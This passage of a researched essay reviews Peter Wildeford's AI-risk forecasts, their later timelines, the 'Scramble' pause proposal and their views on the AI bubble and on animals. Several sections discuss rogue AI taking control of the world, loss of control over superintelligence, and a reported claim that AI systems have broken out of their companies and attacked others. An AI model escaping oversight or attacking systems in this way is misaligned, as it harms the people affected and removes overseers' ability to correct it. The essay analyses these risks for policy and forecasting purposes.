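| Good for humans, but AI or the society that follows it causes another moral disaster | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship that misuses AI controls the world | 4% |
| A rogue AI has made humans extinct | 1% |
| Humans are extinct from another cause, such as nuclear war, a biological disaster or a different AI scenario | 2% |

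To count as "familiar", the world of 2100 would only have to resemble 2023 about as much as 2023 resembled 1946, without growth of, for example, more than 30% a year.

The bad outcomes involving AI total 20%, of which extinction is only one percentage point. This matches Wildeford's view in 2022 that the future is more likely to go wrong through lock-in than through human extinction. Wildeford also put a number on their worry about animals and digital minds, which are the examples for the 6% outcome. The 20% is ten times the figure for extinction from other causes, which supports calling AI unusually large among existential risks. But the list omits disasters without AI that ruin the future and leave survivors, such as a permanent collapse after a nuclear war. Because the listed probabilities already total 100%, Wildeford in effect gave such disasters no chance, which makes AI look larger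 relative to other risks.

Wildeford found "artificial general intelligence" too vague for forecasting timelines and instead used "minimal menace", Caroline Jeanmaire's term for AI that could cause an existential catastrophe on its own.

| Minimal menace AI exists (July 2023 view) | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2035 | 5% |
| Before 2041 | 20% |
| Before 2054 | 50% |
| Before 2400 | 80% |

These figures allow for delays from war, policy or an earlier extinction. The probability is less than half a percentage point for each year up to 2035, then more than two points for each year until 2054. After that, 30 points are spread over almost three and a half centuries. Wildeford therefore did not expect dangerous AI within a few years. His urgency fits better with a belief that governments had a decade or so to prepare.

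Wildeford's two tables together imply that in at least 46% of the cases where minimal menace AI arrives by 2054, it causes neither an existential disaster nor explosive growth before 2101. Wildeford gave a 50% chance to such AI by 2054, but only 27% to all the futures in which the world stops looking familiar by 2100. Even if every one of those futures included such AI by 2054, the other 23 points of the 50% would have to be worlds that build it and still look familiar in 2100. Such worlds are possible if people keep tight control of the AI, or if it can do great harm but cannot transform the economy. Wildeford did not say which they expected.

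Wildeford also gave a 28% chance that, if someone builds minimal menace AI by the end of 2070, it will cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. The chance of someone building it by then must be between 50% and 80%, so the overall risk is between 14% and about 22%. Wildeford's forecasts for rogue control, extinction by rogue AI and an AI-enabled dictatorship add up to 14% by 2100, which roughly agrees, although the 28% also covers catastrophes well after 2100. This agreement shows only that the forecasts are consistent with each other. Wildeford did not show how they derived them, and wrote that they did not know how seriously anyone should take a forecast more than 75 years ahead.

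### Colbourn's challenge

Colbourn questioned the 5% before 2035. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, had convinced Colbourn that dangerous AI might need only more computing power and data, not further discoveries, and that money could buy a hundredfold increase in computing power within a year. Colbourn asked what accounted for the other 95% if that was right. Colbourn also asked how people would survive under a rogue AI, and whether it might need decades to kill everyone, reach a limit to its abilities, or share enough human values to keep people around. Wildeford did not reply to these questions. Wildeford's 9% for rogue control is nine times their figure for extinction by a rogue AI, and nothing in the exchange supports that ratio.

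The two also disagreed about a global moratorium on advanced AI. Wildeford did not share the view that humanity needed an immediate and lengthy moratorium to survive. Wildeford wanted to see the idea explored but guessed that it was politically infeasible, and thought campaigning for it might still help by attracting attention and making smaller demands look reasonable. Wildeford was also unsure whether a moratorium would be a good policy, because computing power could build up during a pause and developers could use it all at once afterward, which might make progress sudden and hard to control.

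Colbourn answered that a pause was becoming more feasible, citing a UN Security Council meeting on AI and the coming British summit. He also argued that it should be indefinite, ending only when the world agreed that someone had solved alignment. But an indefinite pause removes the problem of stored-up computing power only if it holds, and a pause is most likely to break when most governments have accepted it reluctantly. Wildeford's political doubt therefore strengthens the technical doubt about stored-up computing power.

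Colbourn granted that Wildeford's position made sense given their forecasts. If the 28% applies equally to AI that arrives early, the chance of a catastrophe from AI built before 2035 was about 1.4%. That is a very large risk by ordinary standards, but Wildeford expected most of the danger to come later, and they could reasonably prefer policies that looked achievable to an emergency halt. Someone who put 50% on dangerous AI before 2035 would estimate ten times that early risk and see much less time for gradual reform.

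### Testing the ranking against the cross-cause model

In the July answers Wildeford admitted to "a lot of cluelessness" about how to compare causes and hoped the Worldview Investigations Team would help. In November 2023 Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model that Davis and Wildeford helped design. It estimates how much good $1,000 does in global health, animal welfare or existential risk, measured in equivalents of a year of healthy human life. For animals, it scales the benefit by the probability that a species is sentient and by its capacity for welfare. For existential risk, it counts the years of human life that a project saves or loses.

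Users enter a range for each uncertain quantity, and the program runs 150,000 simulations with values drawn at random from those ranges. In most runs an existential risk project changes nothing, because either no catastrophe was coming or one happens anyway. In a few runs the project saves humanity, and in others it accidentally causes extinction.

Over a long future, existential risk projects have by far the highest expected value under the settings the designers found plausible. The best animal projects do much better than the leading global health charities. This supports Wildeford's ranking, but that support comes from the tiny share of runs in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space. With 150,000 runs, a project's average can swing between positive and negative, and it stabilizes only after billions of runs.

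Attitudes to risk matter as much as the averages. Laura Duffy tested several such attitudes in Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, published in October 2023. Duffy compared "risky" existential risk projects, which have large possible effects but may well do nothing or backfire, with "conservative" ones, which have smaller and more dependable effects. Each point in the table is a factor of ten, so a 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. Scores are best compared within a column.

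| Project | Expected value only | Averse to making no difference | Averse to uncertain effects | Averse to the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential risk project, effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years | 5 | –5 | –5 | 4 |
| Conservative project, same period | 4 | –3 | 4 | 3 |
| Risky project, effects last 100 to 1,000 years | 3 | –3 | –3 | 2 |
| Conservative project, same period | 2 | –1 | 2 | 1 |
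| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A slight aversion to making no difference is enough to reverse the ranking. Saving 10 people for certain has the same expected value as a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who would take the gamble only if the chance were at least 3% would reject every existential risk project that Duffy modelled. The table uses a stricter threshold of 5%, which Duffy chose partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, so the column shows what that level of aversion implies, not how many people have it.

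In 2013, Wildeford disliked the idea of a lottery with unknown odds, a view that corresponds to the column for uncertain effects. In that column, a conservative project still ranks near the top, but a risky one ranks below doing nothing. Whether a cautious donor should fund AI policy therefore depends on whether the project is conservative or risky. Advice to governments can backfire, as Wildeford worried a moratorium might, and neither Duffy nor Wildeford measured how often this happens.

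The model's results also depend on how much of the future a user counts. By default, it stops after 1,000 years. In Rethink Priorities' discussion with readers, one critic said this undervalued long-term work by a factor of more than 10²⁰. Another commenter replied that such enormous futures require the risk of extinction to fall almost to zero and stay there, which nobody can confidently predict. The model's developers had failed to agree on the default values and told readers to put very little trust in them.

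One reader also complained that the defaults for AI were far too pessimistic, giving a project costing more than $8 billion only about a 3% chance of success. A developer answered that money might not solve the technical problems, and that getting anyone to adopt the solutions looked "extremely daunting". If adoption is the harder part, Wildeford had reason to prefer policy groups to laboratories, but also to expect those groups to fail often.

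A more serious limitation for Wildeford's purposes is that the model covers extinction and smaller catastrophes, but not outcomes that are as bad as extinction and leave people alive. Those outcomes account for 19 of the 20 points of AI-related harm in Wildeford's July forecasts. Even a user who accepts every setting is therefore testing the case for preventing extinction, while Wildeford's case for AI work rested mostly on preventing rogue control, dictatorship and the mistreatment of other minds. Adding those outcomes to the model could greatly raise the estimated value of AI work, if somebody can show how to make them less likely.

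Writing for Rethink Priorities on 7 November, Davis and Wildeford said they did not take the outputs of such models literally and would judge projects by several theories of choice, not by expected value alone. No theory seemed clearly right to them, and they thought a person might need to be more than 90% sure of one before ignoring the rest. They suspected that the best rule was to "spread our bets across our options". They objected in particular that maximising expected value can require spending everything on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Part of that objection does not apply to Wildeford's forecasts, because a danger of 14% or 20% is not tiny. But the chance that one donation or policy paper averts the danger may well be tiny, which was the doubt they had raised in 2013.

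Wildeford had said in July that their own donations and the priorities of Rethink Priorities were different questions, and the organisation has not followed them in favouring a single cause. When it opened a fund in 2026 that divides donations among causes, it wrote that it was "highly skeptical" that any one cause is clearly superior. The fund's allocation combines 14 moral and empirical outlooks, some of which give no weight to the far future. The organisation's staff acknowledged that an outlook that gives meaningful weight to effects more than 500 years away can still, taken alone, put work on global catastrophes far ahead of everything else.

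## Full-time AI policy work and views of the danger, 2024 to 2026

### From Rethink Priorities to the AI Policy Network

Wildeford reportedly stepped down as co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities in July 2024. They went on to work for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank they had co-founded. IAPS listed them as chief strategy officer, and AI:AM, a live show about AI, still introduced them as being from IAPS on 17 December 2025. By May 2026 they were head of policy at the AI Policy Network, according to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. They therefore probably changed jobs in the first months of 2026.

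The institute's staff page still listed the old title in June 2026, but it was probably out of date. Wildeford described their own role to prospective fellows at MATS as leading policy development at the AI Policy Network, and Wildeford's biography there mentions the institute only as earlier work.

The AI Policy Network tries to build bipartisan support for policies that prepare the US for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at almost all cognitive work. Wildeford describes its work as advocacy, mainly in Washington, and wants proposals ready for "policy windows", the short periods when officials become willing to act. One project offered to fellows was a government strategy for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained AI system. The research organisation RAND had found that no leading AI company could defend its weights against the most capable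 state attackers. Another project was to turn methods for monitoring and containing AI systems into rules a government could enforce.

In October 2024, a few months after Wildeford's reported departure from Rethink Priorities, a reader commented on the 2013 essay to ask when and why Wildeford had come to support work on existential risk. No reply appears there. In later writing, Wildeford explains why they think policy work is urgent, but not when they overcame their earlier doubt.

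Wildeford's fullest case for policy work is *Policy career planning in the age of imminent superintelligence*, published around August 2026 as advice to other people. In an ordinary career, Wildeford wrote, a person might earn about two "impact points" a year for more than 30 years, so spending six years on a doctorate can be worthwhile. But if AI systems may soon automate AI research, a few short periods could account for most of what that person ever achieves, and nobody can reliably predict when those periods will come. Wildeford compared them to March 2020, when some of the people who mattered most in the response to COVID had spent years writing pandemic plans and others were well placed and acted quickly. They advised readers to do preparatory work now but stay free to drop it.

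This is a reason to choose policy over slow research, but it helps only if people can tell which policy work will matter. In 2013 Wildeford cited research showing that experts judge badly when conditions keep changing and feedback is poor. Wildeford now described policy similarly: a proposal that officials ignored in March 2026 might succeed in August. Their answer was to run many small, cheap experiments, which recalls their 2013 advice to explore before committing money. But if old failures stop being informative within months, old successes do too, and a policy group will struggle to build the kind of track record Wildeford once wanted to see before donating. They also wrote that many people had become leading experts in a policy niche within 12 months, but did not say how many others had tried.

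### Earlier dates for advanced AI

Wildeford's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have changed a great deal since July 2023, when Wildeford gave a 5% chance that minimal menace AI, which could cause an existential catastrophe on its own, would exist before 2035. In *GPT-5*, an August 2025 post about OpenAI's new model, Wildeford put the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2033, judging it as likely to arrive by then as later.

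In 2023 Wildeford had called AGI too vague a term for forecasting, and they did not define it in the post. Both forecasts could hold only if there were at least a 45% chance that AGI would exist by 2035 and still be unable to cause a catastrophe by itself. Much more likely, Wildeford had moved their dates forward. They must have done so before the post, because they wrote in it that GPT-5 had confirmed the pace they already expected, but they did not explain the change.

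In the post, Wildeford mainly argued against expecting even faster progress. In December 2024 OpenAI had shown striking results from a model called o3, which suggested that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, might produce very rapid gains during 2025. Wildeford reasoned that GPT-5 should then have been a leap, and it was not. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. Wildeford had predicted 2 hours 54 minutes for GPT-5, and METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes, well within the predicted range. This result counted against AGI by 2027, which some forecasters then took seriously.

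Wildeford thought GPT-5 ruled out such rapid progress, but that conclusion was too strong. In the same post, they guessed that OpenAI had built it on a smaller, faster model than GPT-4.5, possibly chosen for its speed, and described it as a product for ordinary users. A model designed to be cheap and fast is weak evidence of how far a company's methods can go.

A year later, in *Policy career planning*, Wildeford forecast when AI systems would be able to carry out all of AI research and development, which they called recursive self-improvement. They thought this likely in around four years, with roughly a 10% chance that it would be possible within one. If "likely" means at least even odds by the fourth year, the chance must rise to an average of about 18% in each of the other three years, since 0.9 × 0.82³ is about 0.5. Self-improvement could arrive some years before AGI, so the change from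 2033 may be smaller than it looks. Wildeford seems to have still doubted 2027, but only in the sense of thinking so early a date improbable. They had also grown wary of naming dates, because a date implies that everything before it will be fairly normal.

Wildeford's view on timing had moved closer to that of Greg Colbourn, the reader who challenged their 5% figure in 2023. Expecting such AI sooner could by itself make the danger seem far more urgent to Wildeford, even if they still put the chance of it causing a catastrophe at 28%.

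### Loss of control

Wildeford gave no probability of catastrophe in either of their two main 2026 essays. The table compares their 2023 forecasts with the GPT-5 post and their 2026 writing.

| Subject | July 2023 | August 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival of advanced AI | 5% before 2035 and 50% before 2054, for minimal menace AI | AGI as likely as not by 2033; self-improvement likely around 2030 |
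| Existential catastrophe, if such AI exists by the end of 2070 | 28% | No new figure |
| A rogue AI controls the world or has made humans extinct | 10% by 2100 | The central danger, but no new figure |
| A dictatorship that misuses AI controls the world | 4% by 2100 | A subject for more research, with no new figure |
| Good for humans, but another moral disaster follows | 6% by 2100 | Still a concern for animals, with no new figure |

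Loss of control already made up half of the AI-related harm in the 2023 forecasts. In September 2025 Wildeford reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence. In a post the next day, Wildeford (2025) said that scaling AI to superintelligence carried serious dangers and that the overconfidence of AI companies mattered most.

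A year later Wildeford opened *The Scramble* with an imagined emergency meeting at the White House. The president fears that no one will be able to correct or shut down AI systems far smarter than humanity. Wildeford considers recursive self-improvement the most likely route to such systems, because progress could then outpace human understanding. Wildeford expects the president to ask, among other things, how likely a loss of control would be, and leaves that question for others to answer.

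By then they could also cite incidents, writing in *Policy career planning* that AI systems were already capable and misaligned enough to break out of their own companies and attack others. Such incidents make the danger less speculative than it was in 2013 and connect loss of control with cyberattack, which the 2023 forecasts did not list separately. But an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is still very different from one that nobody can stop.

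Wildeford's proposed response begins with a "scramble" of two to four weeks, in which the US government decides to act. An interim deal then gives negotiators about three months to reach a durable agreement. Under the interim deal, American AI companies sign a voluntary charter and check one another's compliance, China joins the arrangement, and governments verify it with tools they already trust, such as satellites, spies and inspectors. Safe superintelligence might follow later, if people want it and know how to build it.

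The plan is to stop before recursive self-improvement, not immediately. In 2023 Wildeford thought a moratorium was politically infeasible and possibly unwise. In 2026 they still saw no political will for an immediate pause. They were "pretty happy" that nobody had paused between 2022 and 2025, because AI had brought benefits and experience that might help with alignment. But they thought a pause would soon be necessary.

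Waiting to pause preserves more of the benefits, but someone has to recognise the last safe moment. Wildeford lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the worry from 2023 that companies could stockpile computing power during a pause. A government that stops too early loses some months of progress, but it may not get another chance if it stops too late. That is a reason to stop early if nobody can measure how close self-improvement is.

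China matters to the plan because a rival could overtake a country that stops. Wildeford guessed that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where the US had stopped, which would let the US get through the scramble and the interim deal and still be ahead. In forum comments, Wildeford defended limits on selling advanced chips to China as a way to protect this lead. They argued that China would agree to a joint pause only if its alternative was "a race they're losing". The controls could work without stopping every chip, because with ten times China's computing power, the US could run ten times as many AI agents even if Chinese models were equally good.

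Wildeford thought China could catch up significantly in chip manufacturing after 2035, so the case for controls is strongest if advanced AI arrives before then. That case also depends on the US being willing to trade its advantage for an agreement, and a government that believes it is winning may prefer to continue the race.

### Why Wildeford thinks AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology

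All these dates depend on companies being able to keep paying for larger systems. In late 2025 many investors suspected a bubble. Wildeford took the possibility seriously in *AI is probably not a bubble*, because OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion that year and make no profit until 2030. OpenAI also planned to raise its annual revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years. The research group Epoch AI found that only seven US companies had achieved that growth within a decade, none of them in less than seven years.

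Wildeford nevertheless thought the business was sounder than the internet companies that failed around 2000, some of which had lost money on every sale. OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, and customers were using new data centres as soon as they opened. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could pay for much of their construction from existing profits. Wildeford thought a closer parallel was the British railway boom of the 1840s, when investors lost fortunes on lines that remained useful for decades.

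They gave a roughly 30% chance of a significant AI-driven market correction within three years, with AI-heavy stocks falling by more than 20%. They thought the most likely outcome, at about 55%, was that OpenAI would renegotiate some of its commitments while AI kept improving. A crash could therefore delay dangerous AI without meaning the danger was imaginary, just as the railway crash did not make trains useless. The three years end in late 2028, so it is too early to score the forecast.

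One reader replied that competition could remove AI companies' profits even if AI transforms the economy, since customers can easily switch between similar models. This is a good objection to high share prices, but it gives little reason to think AI is less dangerous. Lower prices for AI could even spread powerful systems faster.

In a 2026 podcast, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, presented Wildeford as arguing that AI is neither a bubble nor a "normal technology". A "normal technology" usually means one that, like electricity, spreads gradually and gives institutions time to adapt. Wildeford's bubble essay gives a reason to reject the comparison: if current trends continue, AI could eventually automate the entire economy, including the work of improving AI. Another reader objected that METR's tests cover a narrow set of software tasks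 and that a 50% success rate is far too low for automation. This objection weakens the inference from METR's figures to the whole economy, but it does less damage to Wildeford's narrower worry about AI research, because much of that research is software work that people can check and repeat.

### Animals after AGI

In 2022 and 2023, Wildeford feared that AI could serve humans well and continue the harm humans do to animals. They returned to the question in a 2026 forum comment on the claim that if AGI goes well for humans, it will also go well for animals. Wildeford distinguished two meanings of this claim and doubted the causal one, that whatever makes AGI good for humans also makes it good for animals. They doubted it because developers might align AGI with the human values of 2025 by having it imitate people, and those values would not necessarily improve on their own. What happened to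 animals would then depend on how human morality developed.

The other meaning concerns only what would probably happen to animals in worlds that turn out well for humans. Wildeford was more hopeful about this. Such worlds would probably have rapid growth and new technology, and factory farming might make little economic sense in a society that was mostly digital or had spread into space. They considered this "far from guaranteed" and placed themselves "somewhere in the middle".

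Wildeford still held the earlier concern but now gave an economic reason for hope. That reason applies better to farmed animals than to digital minds, the other group included in the earlier concern. A mostly digital society could close every factory farm and still create enormous numbers of unprotected minds.

Wildeford also still considered animal welfare in their political judgements. They supported Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York, citing his work on the RAISE Act, a New York AI safety law, and noting that he is a vegetarian who cares about animals.

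### What the forecasting record can show

Wildeford's predicted dates deserve more attention if Wildeford's earlier forecasts were good. Dylan Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, judged that the predictions Wildeford and the researcher Ajeya Cotra made at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025 were "very, very accurate". Their main mistake was to greatly underestimate how much AI companies would earn. Matthews now works for the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which funds AI safety, and he already trusted the judgement of the forecasters he was writing about. But anyone can check the predictions against what happened in 2025, and MATS lists Wildeford among the top 20 forecasters on Metaculus.

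In the GPT-5 post, Wildeford described all forecasting as continuing past trendlines. This method suits revenue and METR's measurements, which produce new results every few months, but there is no trendline for AI takeovers. Accurate forecasts for 2025 are therefore fair evidence about the pace of progress over the next year or two, weaker evidence about self-improvement around 2030, and almost no evidence about whether superintelligence would escape human control.

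Cotra reported in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that a January forecast about the length of software tasks AI could complete seemed clearly too conservative by early March. Together with the low revenue forecasts, this suggests that even people who expected rapid progress have tended to underestimate it. If that pattern continues, Wildeford's dates may be too late. The pattern doesn't help in the same way with judging the danger, and Matthews notes that people who foresaw the importance of AI still disagree about the risks.

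### The objection to a narrow focus on AI

Matthews once made the main argument against moves like Wildeford's. At a large effective altruism conference in 2015, he found that AI dominated the conversation. He feared that a movement able to help the world's poorest people and most vulnerable animals was becoming preoccupied with speculation about a technology that did not exist. He now considers that view a serious mistake. Several people he met there went on to do influential work on AI, including Chris Olah, who helped found the study of how neural networks work internally and later co-founded Anthropic.

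His change of mind answers only part of the objection, because although AI has turned out to matter enormously, that does not show that one more person or dollar does more good in AI policy than in global health or animal welfare. Olah is an unusually successful example, and a fair test would include people who made the same bet and achieved little. Someone whose job, colleagues and information all concern AI may be slow to notice when another cause becomes the better choice.

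One reply is that AI work is urgent. Wildeford thinks the next one to four years are critical and that people have only "a few more big bets" to make on AI. On that view, donors can return to other causes later, but their chance to act before AI self-improvement will have passed. This argument is persuasive if his dates are roughly right. Postponing other causes still does harm, because a donation next year cannot save a child who dies of malaria this year.

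Neglectedness, or how few people already work on a problem, provides a more direct comparison. Wildeford estimated in *The Scramble* that fewer than 100 full-time workers were thinking seriously about how to monitor and verify limits on advanced AI, and would not be surprised if that number grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold once governments took the danger seriously. An extra person should therefore matter more before the crisis than after it, provided that officials use the work.

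A movement can also keep comparing causes while some of its members specialise, and Rethink Priorities still does so without Wildeford. Wildeford still makes such comparisons too. They call themselves a long-time effective altruist, and in a forum comment they examined a proposal to fund electoral reform as the movement's "most neglected" cause. They pointed out that one electoral reform group had already received more than $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy, and objected that the proposal gave a 20% chance of success "without justification". Wildeford's own plan for AI has a similar gap. In *The Scramble*, they don't estimate the chance that a president will call the emergency meeting, or how much better the outcome would be if advisers had prepared for it.
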